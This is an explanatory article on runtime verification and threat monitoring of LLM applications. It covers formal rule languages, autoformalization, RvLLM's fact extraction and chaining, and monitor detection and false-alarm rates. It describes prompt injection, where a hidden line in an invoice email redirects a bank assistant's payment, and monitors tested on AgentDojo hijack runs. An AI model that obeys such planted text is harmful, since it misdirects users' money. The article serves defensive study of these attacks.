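# Runtime Verification of Language-Model Outputs Against Domain Knowledge, and Threat Monitoring for Applications Built on Language Models

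## What it means to check a language model while it runs

In runtime verification, one program observes another system as it runs and reports whether that system's behaviour breaks a rule written beforehand. Engineers developed the technique for ordinary software, and researchers now apply it to large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots, which generate text piece by piece and can give different answers to the same question. Threat monitoring is a related practice from computer security in which operators log what happens across an application and search the logs for signs of attack or failure. Developers use both to check what an LLM has written or is about to do, because they cannot guarantee in advance what it will write.

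### A bank's assistant and its parts

An LLM-enabled application is software with an LLM as a core component, together with its interface, data sources, tools and access controls. For example, a bank's assistant might answer questions about the bank's policies and send payments. A customer asks it to pay the plumber's invoice from yesterday's email and to say whether a payment of that size needs a second approval.

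*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of such an application into eight stages, only some of which involve the LLM. An ordinary program, the client, receives the message, looks up the available tools and assembles a prompt. The prompt is all the text the LLM receives, including the bank's standing instructions, the customer's message and anything else the client adds. Some of the added text comes from retrieval, a search for relevant documents, which here finds the policy manual's page on payment approvals. Some comes from memory, which holds notes from earlier exchanges. The LLM replies with a plan that may include tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function, such as searching the mailbox or sending 480 euros to a given account. The client runs the tools, puts the results into a new prompt, obtains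 the final answer and delivers it. The middle steps can repeat many times. An LLM that works towards a goal by repeating such steps, and can call tools along the way, is an agent.

The LLM only produces a request to move money. The client carries it out, so the request can be checked first. The LLM also receives everything as text, and nothing in that text reliably separates the bank's instructions from the contents of an email. A line hidden in the invoice that tells the assistant to use a different account number can therefore work as a command. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction.

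### Testing, proof and observation

Before launch, the bank's staff can test the assistant by asking it two thousand questions and marking the answers. This covers only those two thousand questions, because each test examines one specific input rather than all the inputs the system may receive (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*).

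Formal verification is a mathematical proof that ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X, where f is the system, X is the set of permitted inputs and ψ is the property being checked. In practice, the verifying program searches for a counterexample, an x for which ψ(f(x)) is false. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

Runtime verification checks the conversation that a real customer is having. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) contrasts it with model checking, a kind of formal verification that explores every possible execution of a model of the system. A runtime check needs no such model and can work on a black box. *Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models* (2013) places the technique between testing and formal verification, because it checks observed behaviour, as a test does, against a formal property, as a proof does. A runtime checker does not invent inputs as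 a tester does, so it can find a fault only once a customer has triggered it.

### Why nobody proves a whole LLM correct

A proof would be better, but the first obstacle is the number of possible inputs. LLMs process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 prompts of just ten tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier without access to the model's internals must, in the worst case, query every one of them.

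Verifiers that do look inside the network avoid this enumeration. They take a whole region of inputs at once and compute a range that is certain to contain every output. That range can be wider than necessary, as a toy example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin shows. Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next adds the two results. The sum is 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. The method that needs the least computation gives each intermediate result its own interval, from −2 to 2, and adds the intervals, which yields −4 to 4. This range is twice as wide as the true one because the method does not track that x₂ cancels out. Over many layers the ranges can become too wide to prove anything. Tighter methods exist but need far more memory. Finding an exact answer is NP-complete even for networks built from the simplest common units, and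 every known method for NP-complete problems can take exponential time.

The results so far are consistent with this. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the networks on which the field's best tools competed. The largest, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, whereas LLMs commonly have billions. The sentence classifier had about 4,000. There were also two vision transformers, image models with the same basic architecture as LLMs, but their proposers had cut them down to between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters to make them tractable.

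These proofs also establish only narrow properties. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, worked on ten small models that classify the sentiment of a text. They tried to prove that a model's label stays the same when the numerical representations of chosen words shift by no more than a set distance. Such a proof protects against some attacks that swap in synonyms, but it does not show that the label was right.

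Researchers disagree about how permanent the obstacle is. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. Zhang and colleagues (2026) think guarantees like those for ordinary software are fundamentally unattainable because LLMs are non-deterministic. Randomness alone is a weak reason, since a proof can treat the random seed as another input and cover all seeds. Stronger reasons are the models' size and the lack of any formal statement of what counts as a correct answer about overdrafts. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, adds that developers continually update LLMs, so a proof about one version may not hold for the next.

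Proof is more feasible for the code around the LLM. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers used the company's model Claude to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. A bank might well obtain a proof that its payment module never overdraws an account, whatever the LLM requests, but it would still have no proof that the assistant explains the overdraft policy correctly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, therefore treats runtime verification as a complement to proof rather than a substitute.

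### Rules, traces and verdicts

A specification is the set of formal rules against which a program checks behaviour. One rule for the bank might be that every payment needs the customer's earlier approval of that payee. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, write rules of this shape in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time:

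□ ∀p (pay(p) → ◆ approved(p))

The box means "at every moment" and the diamond means "at some earlier moment". The whole line means that at every moment, for every payee p, if a payment to p occurs, then p was approved at some earlier moment. Pay and approved are predicates, which are named properties that are true or false of a given object.

The trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one run. It does not include the model's internal reasoning, which Kekatos and colleagues neither observe nor constrain. A monitor is the program that reads the trace and issues a verdict. For example, a trace might show a request to pay the plumber, a mailbox search, the customer's confirmation of the plumber's account, and then a payment to that account. The monitor finds no violation. If an instruction planted in an email causes the payment to go to a different account, the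 trace contains no earlier approval of that payee, and the monitor reports a violation at the payment step.

In Bollig's account, a monitor's verdict is true, false or undecided. It is often undecided because the monitor sees only the part of the run that has happened so far. A single unapproved payment breaks the bank's rule, but after ten approved payments the verdict is still undecided, since the eleventh may break it. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) stresses that a monitor in the strict sense does not alter the run. Blocking or changing the payment goes beyond monitoring and is called enforcement.

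A monitor can apply its rule correctly and still reach the wrong verdict if the rule doesn't capture what its author meant. If the bank's engineers count any "yes" in the chat as an approval, the monitor will treat a customer's yes to a question about paperless statements as approval of a payment. Amster (2026), in *claimcheck*, observes the same weakness in proofs, which can show that a program meets its specification without showing that the specification captures what its author meant. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no system that uses verified steps to turn ambiguous natural-language requirements into a complete and correct formal specification.

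For some rules, no checker can be right about every output. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a guard, a program that judges a finished output, can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if the rule is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always gives the right yes or no. They assume an LLM that can produce any finite text. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on false statements of arithmetic is not, so every guard enforcing it errs on infinitely many outputs. If the errors were finite in number, a programmer could add a list of corrections to the guard and get an algorithm that decides the rule, but no such algorithm exists for an undecidable rule.

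The theorem does not establish how often a guard errs in ordinary use, as Amer and colleagues note. It does give a reason to prefer checks on actions to checks on text. A monitor that sees every action before it happens, and can stop it, can exactly enforce a ban on a named set of actions, such as payments to accounts outside an approved list.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a monitor works. The detection rate is the share of real violations or attacks that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Many papers report the true positive rate, which is the detection rate, and the true negative rate, which is one minus the false alarm rate. Neither number is enough alone, because a monitor that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

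Kekatos and colleagues measured both on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which planted text tries to hijack agents at work on banking, office and travel tasks. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Of 1,931 runs in which the attack succeeded, their monitor flagged 1,354, a detection rate of 70.1%. Of 123 runs with no attack it flagged 36, a false alarm rate of 29.3%. (With so few harmless runs, the 95% confidence interval stretches from 22.0% to 37.8%.)

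If a bank used that monitor on 10,000 conversations a day, ten of them hijacked, the monitor would flag about seven of the ten and about 2,930 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so roughly one alarm in 420 would be real. With a false alarm rate of 1% and the same detection rate, about one alarm in 15 would be real. When attacks are rare, people can act on the alarms only if the false alarm rate is low. Kekatos and colleagues consider their general rules suitable for sorting cases for human review but not for automatic blocking. At this volume, even human review of the flagged cases would require a large team.

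### Two jobs with different blind spots

Checking answers against domain rules and monitoring the application for threats are separate jobs, and the bank needs both. Suppose Anna asks the assistant for her overdraft limit and the fee for exceeding it, and gets a correct answer. To save computing time, the client stores the answer in a cache of earlier results, but indexes it only by the wording of the question. An hour later Ben asks the same question and receives Anna's answer. The fee matches the bank's policy and the limit matches Anna's account, so checking the text against those facts finds no violation. The mistake is visible in a log that records whose session created each cache entry and whose session used it. Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this cross-context disclosure and list it among fourteen categories of threat.

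Then Ben asks whether a payment of 12,000 euros needs a second approval. The policy manual requires one above 10,000 euros. The client retrieves the right page, but the LLM answers no. There has been no attack, since the prompt is ordinary, the document is genuine and no tool has run. Searching the logs for signs of attack therefore finds nothing, but checking the answer against the manual's threshold catches the error. LLMs make such mistakes without being attacked. *RVLLM* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), whose tool RvLLM tests answers against experts' rules, reports that several models of the time misjudged which of two decimal numbers was larger.

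Checking answers and monitoring threats differ mainly in the evidence they use. A check on answers uses the text and the policy, while threat monitoring uses identities, sources, caches and tool activity. Payments often require both kinds of evidence, since a transfer can be dangerous, as Kekatos and colleagues put it, "because of where its payee came from". The division between the two jobs is not simply one between honest mistakes and attacks. The list of fourteen threats includes misinformation and model drift (a gradual change in behaviour as inputs or documents change), neither of which needs an attacker. Conversely, a formal rule can restrict account details to the account's holder, provided the trace records who the holder and the recipient are.

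The two jobs also have different origins. Rule checking comes from the runtime verification of ordinary software and from rule-based expert systems, programs popular in the 1980s that stored specialists' knowledge as explicit rules. According to Zhang and colleagues (2025), expert systems declined because they handled incomplete information badly and nobody could write enough rules for an open-ended domain. They propose letting the LLM produce the answers and using explicit rules to check them, since even a partial set of rules is useful for checking. Threat monitoring comes from endpoint detection and response, in which security teams continuously record activity on an organisation's computers and investigate what looks wrong. Zhang and colleagues (2026) want the same for LLM-enabled applications but expect it to be harder. Faults in conventional software tend to show explicit symptoms with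 known signatures, whereas a successful attack on an LLM may leave only a fluent reply that is harmful in its context.

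## Writing domain rules that a program can check

Lawmakers write regulations for people, who fill the gaps with common sense. A monitor cannot do that, so somebody has to restate the regulation more exactly. Singapore's rapid transit regulations, for example, forbid anyone to chew gum of any kind, or to try to, anywhere on railway premises. Zhang and colleagues (2025), who developed the checking tool RvLLM, start by defining two predicates, each with a description in plain English:

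- InRailway(x): person x is in some part of the railway premises.
- ChewGum(x): person x consumes or attempts to consume chewing gum or bubble gum.

They then connect the two:

InRailway(x) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(x)

The arrow stands for "implies" and ¬ for "not". For every person x, if x is on railway premises, x is not consuming gum.

A program can compute with the arrow and the negation, but the descriptions are still in English, so while the monitor runs, an LLM has to decide from a text whether each one holds. The formula is no clearer than the regulation about whether a footbridge to the station counts as railway premises. A text may also contain too little information to decide, so a predicate can be true, false or unknown. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Alex chews gum on a crowded train and the gum lands on a stranger's shirt. ChewGum is true of Alex and unknown, rather than false,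 of the stranger.

### The Expert Specification Language

Zhang and colleagues call their notation the Expert Specification Language (ESL) and intend it for specialists with little training in programming or logic. An ESL specification consists of a list of variables, a list of predicates with their descriptions, and a list of rules. Every rule has the shape

∀x (f(x) ⇒ g(x))

where ∀x means "for every x", and f and g contain no further "every" or "some". There can be several variables, and authors leave out the ∀ when they write a rule down. Predicates can also apply to constants and functions, which makes room for laws of algebra. The rule IsGreater(x, y) ∧ IsGreater(z, 0) ⇒ IsGreater(x·z, y·z), with ∧ for "and", means that multiplying both sides of an inequality by a positive number preserves it.

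ESL rules must also be in what Zhang and colleagues call deductive normal form:

D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ … ∨ Dₘ ⇒ C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ

Here ∨ stands for "or". Each D is a conjunction, a set of conditions joined by "and", and each C is a disjunction, a set of conditions joined by "or". The left side lists the situations that trigger the rule, and the right side lists the duties that then apply. Suppose a bank requires a second approval or a branch visit, and also a log entry, for any payment that is both large and foreign and for any payment to a new payee:

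(Large(p) ∧ Foreign(p)) ∨ NewPayee(p) ⇒ (SecondApproval(p) ∨ BranchVisit(p)) ∧ Logged(p)

A program can break this up mechanically. Two triggers and two duties give four smaller implications, such as NewPayee(p) ⇒ Logged(p). Two of the four still end in an "or", and the program splits each of those again. For example, NewPayee(p) ⇒ SecondApproval(p) ∨ BranchVisit(p) becomes a pair of rules:

NewPayee(p) ∧ ¬SecondApproval(p) ⇒ BranchVisit(p)

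NewPayee(p) ∧ ¬BranchVisit(p) ⇒ SecondApproval(p)

The result is six rules, each with a single conclusion, that the monitor can apply one at a time. If everything on the left of a rule is true, the right must be true as well. Any implication without "every" or "some" inside it has an equivalent in this form, though sometimes a much longer one.

ESL's main limits come from allowing only "for every". It cannot state that any large payment needs the approval of some employee other than the one who entered it, because that rule requires an employee with a certain property to exist for each payment. ESL can handle "some" in the "if" part of a rule, because "if some employee objects, stop the payment" is equivalent to "for every employee, if that employee objects, stop the payment". But an exception can put "some" in the "then" part, which ESL cannot express. For example, a gum ban with the clause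 "unless some officer has given permission" means that whoever chews gum on the premises must have an officer's permission. A rule's author can get around this with a predicate such as HasIndependentApproval(p), but then the LLM has to find the approver and compare the two names, which the formal rule should have done.

ESL also has no operators for time. The bank requires an earlier approval of the payee for every payment, so the rule must express both that an approval exists and that it came before the payment. Rules like this need temporal logic. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ESL's expressiveness is limited and plan to add operators.

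Within these limits, one research scientist interpreted the transit law and encoded 31 of its 53 regulations in only three days. We can't infer from this how long a transport official, the kind of author ESL is for, would need. The same rules can serve any application that has to respect that law, but a monitor that uses them can't check the other 22 regulations.

### Other languages for rules

Many rules depend on numbers, and RvLLM has no arithmetic of its own. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true together, can supply it. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, formalized the eligibility rules of CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, for an SMT solver, which handles numbers as well as logic. Their income rule is

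GrossIncome > GrossIncomeLimit(HouseholdSize) ⇒ ¬Eligible

In one of Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla's cases, a person living alone had a gross income of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082. The solver compares the two amounts itself. If the formulas and the facts conflict, it also returns a small set of formulas that cannot be true together. Each formula is stored with its legal citation, so a reviewer can see which provision is at issue. The F1 score for identifying provisions, which penalizes both missed and wrongly named ones, was 0.83 for citizenship rules but 0.51 for income rules.

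A solver can also check the rules before any case arrives, for instance to find out whether two of them contradict each other. No algorithm can do this for every program, which is the main argument against writing rules as ordinary code. The argument for code is that company policies often require counting, loops and branches. In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026), of the company Plurai, give the example of a support assistant that must hand a conversation over to a person once the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times, even in different words. In Python this is a short loop with a counter. Written as a logical implication, it needs three variables for three turns and a condition that all three are different, and it becomes unwieldy if the policy changes the threshold to ten.

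Probabilistic rules carry weights, and the monitor adds up the evidence. One such method, RLIE, derives rules in plain language from labelled examples and combines them by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. That suits questions on which no single clue is decisive, such as whether a message puts undue pressure on a customer. It suits a legal ban badly, because several rules that a reply satisfies can outweigh the one it breaks. In Mazza and Levi's tests on two tasks, with the small OpenAI model GPT-5.4 nano, RLIE judged 58% and 73% of cases correctly, compared with 82% and 87% for their own system, which composes its verdicts in code. (They designed the rival method, so an independent comparison would be worth more.)

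The most expressive option is Lean, a language for mathematical statements and proofs with a program that checks every step. It can state rules that use "there exists", or a rule about interest over any number of months. But a person or an AI system must supply a proof that a given answer complies, and failing to find one does not show that the answer breaks the rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* ranks theorem proving as the highest level of assurance, but found it used only for agents that output code.

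For thresholds and approvals like the bank's, solver formulas look like the best default, since the bank can both audit and run them. Code makes sense where a policy requires counting or looping. Weights are better for ranking cases for human review than for deciding them, and Lean is worth the effort for parts that rarely change, such as the checking program.

### Translations that parse and are still wrong

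A bank's policy manual can run to thousands of pages, and at ten rules a day nobody will finish it. The obvious remedy is autoformalization, the automatic translation of natural-language text into formal logic or code, usually by an LLM. A program can easily reject a translation with a missing bracket. It is much harder to notice a well-formed formula that expresses a different rule. Consider two translations of "payments above 10,000 euros need a second approval":

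Amount(p) > 10,000 ⇒ SecondApproval(p)

SecondApproval(p) ⇒ Amount(p) > 10,000

Both are valid formulas. An unapproved payment of 12,000 euros does not break the reversed one, so the monitor reports no violation, which may be worse than having no monitor.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that between 24.8% and 34.2% of translations from English into the Planning Domain Definition Language were correct on one benchmark. Programmers use this language to describe a starting situation and a goal for planning software. The numbers come from *Planetarium*, by Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), who gave models English descriptions of toy problems (stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, painting floor tiles) to translate. To mark the answers, they turned each translation and its reference solution into graphs, added every fact that must hold whenever the goal is reached, and tested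 whether the graphs matched, so an answer could be correct even if it was written differently from the reference.

Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were valid code and 94.4% described a problem that planning software could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. Google's Gemma 2 27B described the right problem in 34.2% of its translations after additional training on the task. The 24.8% and 34.2% are the scores of two particular models from 2024, not a range for LLMs in general.

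These results are weak evidence about current models, which are several generations newer. Many of the errors also arose because the models kept adding object types, which are common in published examples of the planning language but absent from two of the three toy domains. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored the added types. The gap between 94.4% and 24.8% is still relevant, because it shows that a planner's acceptance of a translation was almost no evidence that the translation had the right meaning.

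### Translating five times

If a sentence has two readings, an LLM that translates it repeatedly will sometimes pick one and sometimes the other. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, use this as a test for ambiguity. Their system, VERIMED, has Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each requirement five times, and a solver compares the results in pairs. For translations A and B, and background facts C such as "flow rates are never negative", the solver searches for a situation that satisfies

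C ∧ A ∧ ¬B

and for one that satisfies

C ∧ B ∧ ¬A

The two translations are equivalent, even if they look different, when there is no situation in which they disagree. If there is one, the solver returns an example.

Hall and Eiers tried this on 64 safety requirements for a haemodialysis machine, which filters the blood of patients with kidney failure. Twelve requirements were ambiguous. Two of them set limits for air in the blood line, one for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and the other for "200 to 400 mL/min", and the translations disagreed at exactly 200 mL/min. VERIMED returns each ambiguous requirement to the LLM, which rewrites it until all five translations agree. A person then reviews the new wording. The LLM reached agreement on all twelve.

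The review matters because agreement shows only that the model now interprets the sentence consistently. Somebody who knows the machine has to say whether a flow of 200 belongs to the lower range or the upper one. If the model makes the same mistake every time, its five translations will still match. Hall and Eiers ran a second check with the same weakness. They had the formulas translated into English and back, and all 64 results were equivalent to the originals. But if the original formula is wrong, an accurate English translation describes the wrong rule, and the new formula reproduces it. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that such checks are incomplete and that a formula can pass some of them while missing part of the intended meaning.

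### The reading that is safe to enforce

When translations of a rule disagree, the most frequent one can be wrong. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), a paper from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes such a case. The rule concerns API Gateway, an AWS service that receives requests on behalf of other programs, and requires every method (a kind of request) in a deployed version to have logging switched on. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten formulas for the rule, and a solver sorted them into four groups of equivalent formulas. Let M stand for "at least one method exists" and L for "every existing method has logging on". The largest group, with four formulas, meant M ⇒ L. The next largest, with three, meant M ∧ L. They differ only when no method exists, which the first allows and the second forbids. AWS treats that case as a violation, so the most frequent formula would let violations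 through.

Acar and Goldweber therefore ask how strong a formula must be for its purpose. A formula is sufficient if everything it admits complies with the intended rule. A monitor that enforces a sufficient formula may block something harmless, but it never lets a violation through. A formula is necessary if everything that complies with the intended rule satisfies the formula. A necessary formula suits a program that relies on someone else having followed the rule.

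To find a sufficient formula, they arrange the candidates by logical strength in what they call an entailment graph. The search starts with the strongest candidate and moves step by step to weaker ones. Moving from a formula u to a weaker formula v would make the monitor admit additional cases, exactly those that satisfy v ∧ ¬u. An LLM checks whether these cases comply with the original English sentence, and the search moves to v only if they do.

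One example is the sentence "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." The strongest usable candidate formula requires certificates from both sides of the connection and a signed token that authorizes payments. A weaker candidate requires only the certificates, so it also allows requests that have certificates but no token. The service must follow the card industry's security standard, which requires authorization specific to payments, so the LLM rejects the weaker formula and the stricter one is kept.

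Only a wrong "yes" from the LLM can admit a violation, while a wrong "no" makes the monitor stricter than it needs to be. Acar and Goldweber give a computer-checked proof in Lean that if every "yes" is right, the chosen formula is sufficient no matter how poor the candidates were.

They tested the method on 64 security rules for AWS. For 44 rules, all candidates were equivalent. For the other 20, an expert compared each method's choice with how AWS treated compliant and violating configurations. The graph search chose a sufficient formula every time, though two were stricter than necessary, while majority voting chose an insufficient one in 5 cases. When the researchers removed the graph and had the same LLM judge each formula as a whole, it was wrong in the unsafe direction in 5 cases and rejected every candidate in 6. The LLM was evidently better at answering questions about the difference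 between two formulas than questions about an entire formula.

The results were worse in a larger study of 152 disputed statements. The researchers found three choices that were too weak because of the LLM's mistakes, and ten sets of candidates that contained no sufficient formula. They count those ten as abstentions and report at least 98% safe choices. But the program had not abstained in those cases. It assumes that the strongest candidates are sufficient, which the proof does not cover, and only a manual review revealed the ten cases. A bank that ran the program as built would have received at least 13 inadequate formulas out of 152. The true number may be higher, since people inspected only the choices that Claude Opus 4.6 had flagged, and the same model had written the candidates and judged the steps.

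Preferring strict formulas also leads to more false alarms at runtime, since every harmless case that a formula forbids triggers one. If the alarm only goes to a reviewer, a bank might reasonably choose a weaker formula than it would for automatic blocking.

### Compiling a whole policy

Mazza and Levi's system, SCOPE, translates a whole policy into code rather than translating each sentence into logic. The program has three kinds of parts: yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions for a small, cheap model; fixed functions that extract a value or passage from the text; and Python code that selects which question to ask about which passage and combines the answers.

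The process starts with the whole policy as a single question. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, examines the program's errors on examples that people have labelled, traces each error to a badly worded question or a fault in the code, and rewrites that part. It then invents examples on which the program and the policy are likely to give different answers. A separate run of Opus labels each example using only the policy, and the example is kept only if that label matches the intended one. The cycle repeats at most eight times. The invented examples improved accuracy on three of the four test tasks and made no difference on the fourth.

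With GPT-5.4 nano answering the questions, scores on the four tasks were between 78% and 87%, compared with 38% to 60% when the same model judged the policy in one go. The much larger GPT-5.5 scored higher still without any compilation, at 82% to 94%, but its verdicts were less stable. On the task that Mazza and Levi repeated five times, GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once in 37% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for compiled programs running on two open-weight models. A bank that has to treat similar customers alike might accept slightly lower accuracy in return for this consistency.

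SCOPE offers no formal guarantee. Mazza and Levi write that a program's correctness depends on how the labelling model interprets the policy, and that verifying such programs is an open problem. If Opus misinterprets a clause, it labels the new examples accordingly, and the compiled program will consistently repeat the error.

### Testing a specification before use

However the bank obtains its rules, it can test them before the monitor sees a customer. Hall and Eiers begin by asking a solver whether all the rules can be true together. The test is useful but weak, because a conditional rule holds whenever its condition is false. A specification made up only of bans, like the one on chewing gum, always passes, since an empty station satisfies every ban. Consider two rules for the bank:

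Large(p) ⇒ SecondApproval(p)

Instant(p) ⇒ ¬SecondApproval(p)

A small payment satisfies both rules, so the solver finds no contradiction, yet no large instant payment can comply. VERIMED's other audits would miss this too. They check whether each rule can apply, whether a case can break it, and whether it already follows from the other rules, and both of these rules pass. The engineers should therefore also check, for each pair of rules, whether both conditions can hold at once with all the rules in force. For 31 rules that makes 465 pairs, which is little work for a solver. If both conditions can't hold at once, someone has to decide whether the rules conflict or the bank means to forbid large instant payments.

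A specification can also contain rules that never fire. In the dialysis requirements, one rule stops the blood pump if the pressure in the vein line falls below its lower limit, but another states that the pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. Taken literally, the second rule means the emergency stop can never trigger. Hall and Eiers found the problem only when they tested the stop's condition against the other requirements as well as the background facts. The solver should therefore check whether a rule's condition can be true given everything else in the specification. The bank can also replay last year's conversations and look at any rule that never applied.

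Repeated translation will find many of the unclear limits and misplaced "ands" and "ors", but it won't find vagueness inside a predicate. Five translations of the gum ban would all use InRailway(x), and the solver would report them as equivalent even though nobody has decided whether the footbridge counts as part of the railway. To find this vagueness, engineers can give borderline cases to a few colleagues and, several times, to the LLM that will extract the facts. Where the verdicts vary, the predicate's description needs another sentence. SCOPE automates part of this work by writing examples that target individual questions whose wording may have drifted from the policy.

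The last test uses cases with a known outcome. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla used a solver to check whether the agency's explanations in 50 public decisions on CalFresh appeals were consistent with the law and the outcome. Then they reversed each outcome, kept the explanation, and checked whether the solver found a conflict. The solver gave the expected verdict 97.7% of the time. But this was an easy test, because they chose cases that rest on a single provision, and an explanation that cites excessive income clearly contradicts an approval. A harder set would include payments of 9,999, 10,000 and 10,001 euros, cases that fall under two rules at once, and every exception in the manual.

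Introducing deliberate errors into the rules can show whether the test set is hard enough. Hall and Eiers altered the 64 dialysis requirements one at a time, in one case reversing what the machine must do when the dialysis fluid is colder than 33°C. None of the altered specifications contained a contradiction, so a consistency check would have missed every error. A solver found 63 of the 64 by comparing the altered formulas with the originals. A bank that has just translated its policy has no trusted formulas to compare against, but it can still alter a rule and see whether the verdict changes on any of its test cases. If none changes, the solver can construct a payment on which the two versions give different verdicts. Someone who knows the policy can then say which verdict is right, and the bank can add the payment to the test set.

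## Turning an answer into facts and testing them against the rules

A monitor's rules are written as predicates, so it can't apply them directly to the sentences an assistant writes. RvLLM and Amazon's commercial service, Automated Reasoning checks, both use an LLM to extract facts from the text and an ordinary program to test those facts against the rules. RvLLM's program works forward from the known facts, one rule at a time, while Amazon's uses a solver, which finds consequences that RvLLM misses.

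### What the text leaves open

In RvLLM, built by Zhang and colleagues, an LLM called the perception agent extracts the facts. It reads the user's question and the answer, lists the objects they mention, and marks predicates as true, false or unknown for those objects. In the scene on the crowded train, the objects are Alex and the stranger. InRailway is true of both, but ChewGum is unknown for the stranger.

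The "unknown" reflects the open-world assumption, under which a statement that the text neither supports nor contradicts may be true or false. Many databases use the opposite, closed-world assumption, under which anything missing from the record is false. If a timetable lists no train at 3:10, travellers rightly conclude that there isn't one. A chatbot's answer isn't a complete record, so the absence of a fact from it is much weaker evidence that the fact is false.

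Suppose the bank's assistant writes that it will send 12,000 euros to a supplier and doesn't mention a second approval. A closed-world monitor treats the approval as missing and raises an alarm, even if a manager approved the payment this morning. An open-world monitor treats it as unknown, so it doesn't raise an alarm yet, even if nobody approved the payment. The bank would do best to combine the two by looking up approvals in its payment system, where a missing entry means there was no approval, and treating whatever only the conversation could reveal as unknown.

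A single "unknown" can also hide a contradiction in the LLM's answers. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) asks an LLM separately whether it can verify each statement and whether it can refute it. An LLM that can do neither lacks knowledge, and one that claims to do both is inconsistent. In the paper's example, the LLM could neither verify nor refute that the discovery of America occurred in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered it.

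On two sets of factual questions, asking both ways raised the macro-F1 score, a version of F1 that weights every label equally, by about 6 percentage points, but the method abstained on uncertain and inconsistent cases. Allen and colleagues tested what the LLM remembers from training, but a monitor could ask the same pair of questions about what a text supports.

### From general rules to particular objects

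The extracted facts concern Alex or a particular payment, while the rules concern any x. RvLLM connects them by binding, which means substituting objects for variables. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a question about whether 15.2 or 15.12 is larger. The rule is the law about multiplying an inequality by a positive number:

IsGreater(x, y) ∧ IsGreater(z, 0) ⇒ IsGreater(x·z, y·z)

Suppose the model answers, correctly, that 15.2 is larger. The perception agent finds two objects and records two facts: IsGreater(15.2, 15.12) is true and IsGreater(15.12, 15.2) is false. RvLLM can bind x and y in either order, but it has nothing to substitute for z, because the text contains no third number. Zhang and colleagues call this a partial binding, as opposed to a complete binding, in which every condition on the left of the rule has a truth value.

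RvLLM can run at two levels. At Level 1 it uses only complete bindings, so here it has no formula to test and stops without finding anything. At Level 2 the perception agent fills the gap with an object that makes the condition true. It picks 10, since 10 is greater than 0, and RvLLM obtains two formulas:

IsGreater(15.2, 15.12) ∧ IsGreater(10, 0) ⇒ IsGreater(152, 151.2)

IsGreater(15.12, 15.2) ∧ IsGreater(10, 0) ⇒ IsGreater(151.2, 152)

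Level 2 is harmless in this example because any positive number would do. It is riskier for a rule that links a payment to the employee who approved it. If the conversation names no such employee and the LLM invents one, the monitor will use an approval that never happened as a fact. Level 1 leaves such a rule unused, which is probably the less harmful failure for rules about people and events.

Before reasoning with the formulas, RvLLM rewrites them so that each has a single literal (a statement or its negation) on the right-hand side. The same splitting turned one payment rule into six in the discussion of the Expert Specification Language. The two formulas about 152 and 151.2 already have this form.

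### Forward chaining and the follow-up question

RvLLM then applies forward chaining, a method from expert systems that starts with known facts and keeps adding whatever the rules imply. It builds a graph with one node for each literal and one for the left side of each rule. Arrows run from each condition to the left side of its rule, and from there to the rule's conclusion.

The program also keeps a list of true literals and a list of false ones. When all the conditions on a rule's left side are on the true list, it adds the conclusion to the true list and the conclusion's negation to the false list. It stops when neither list changes or when the same literal appears on both, which is a contradiction.

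For the two numbers, the true list starts with IsGreater(15.2, 15.12) and IsGreater(10, 0), and the false list with IsGreater(15.12, 15.2). Both conditions of the first formula are on the true list, so the program adds one new fact, IsGreater(152, 151.2). The second formula has a false condition and adds nothing. The program finds no contradiction.

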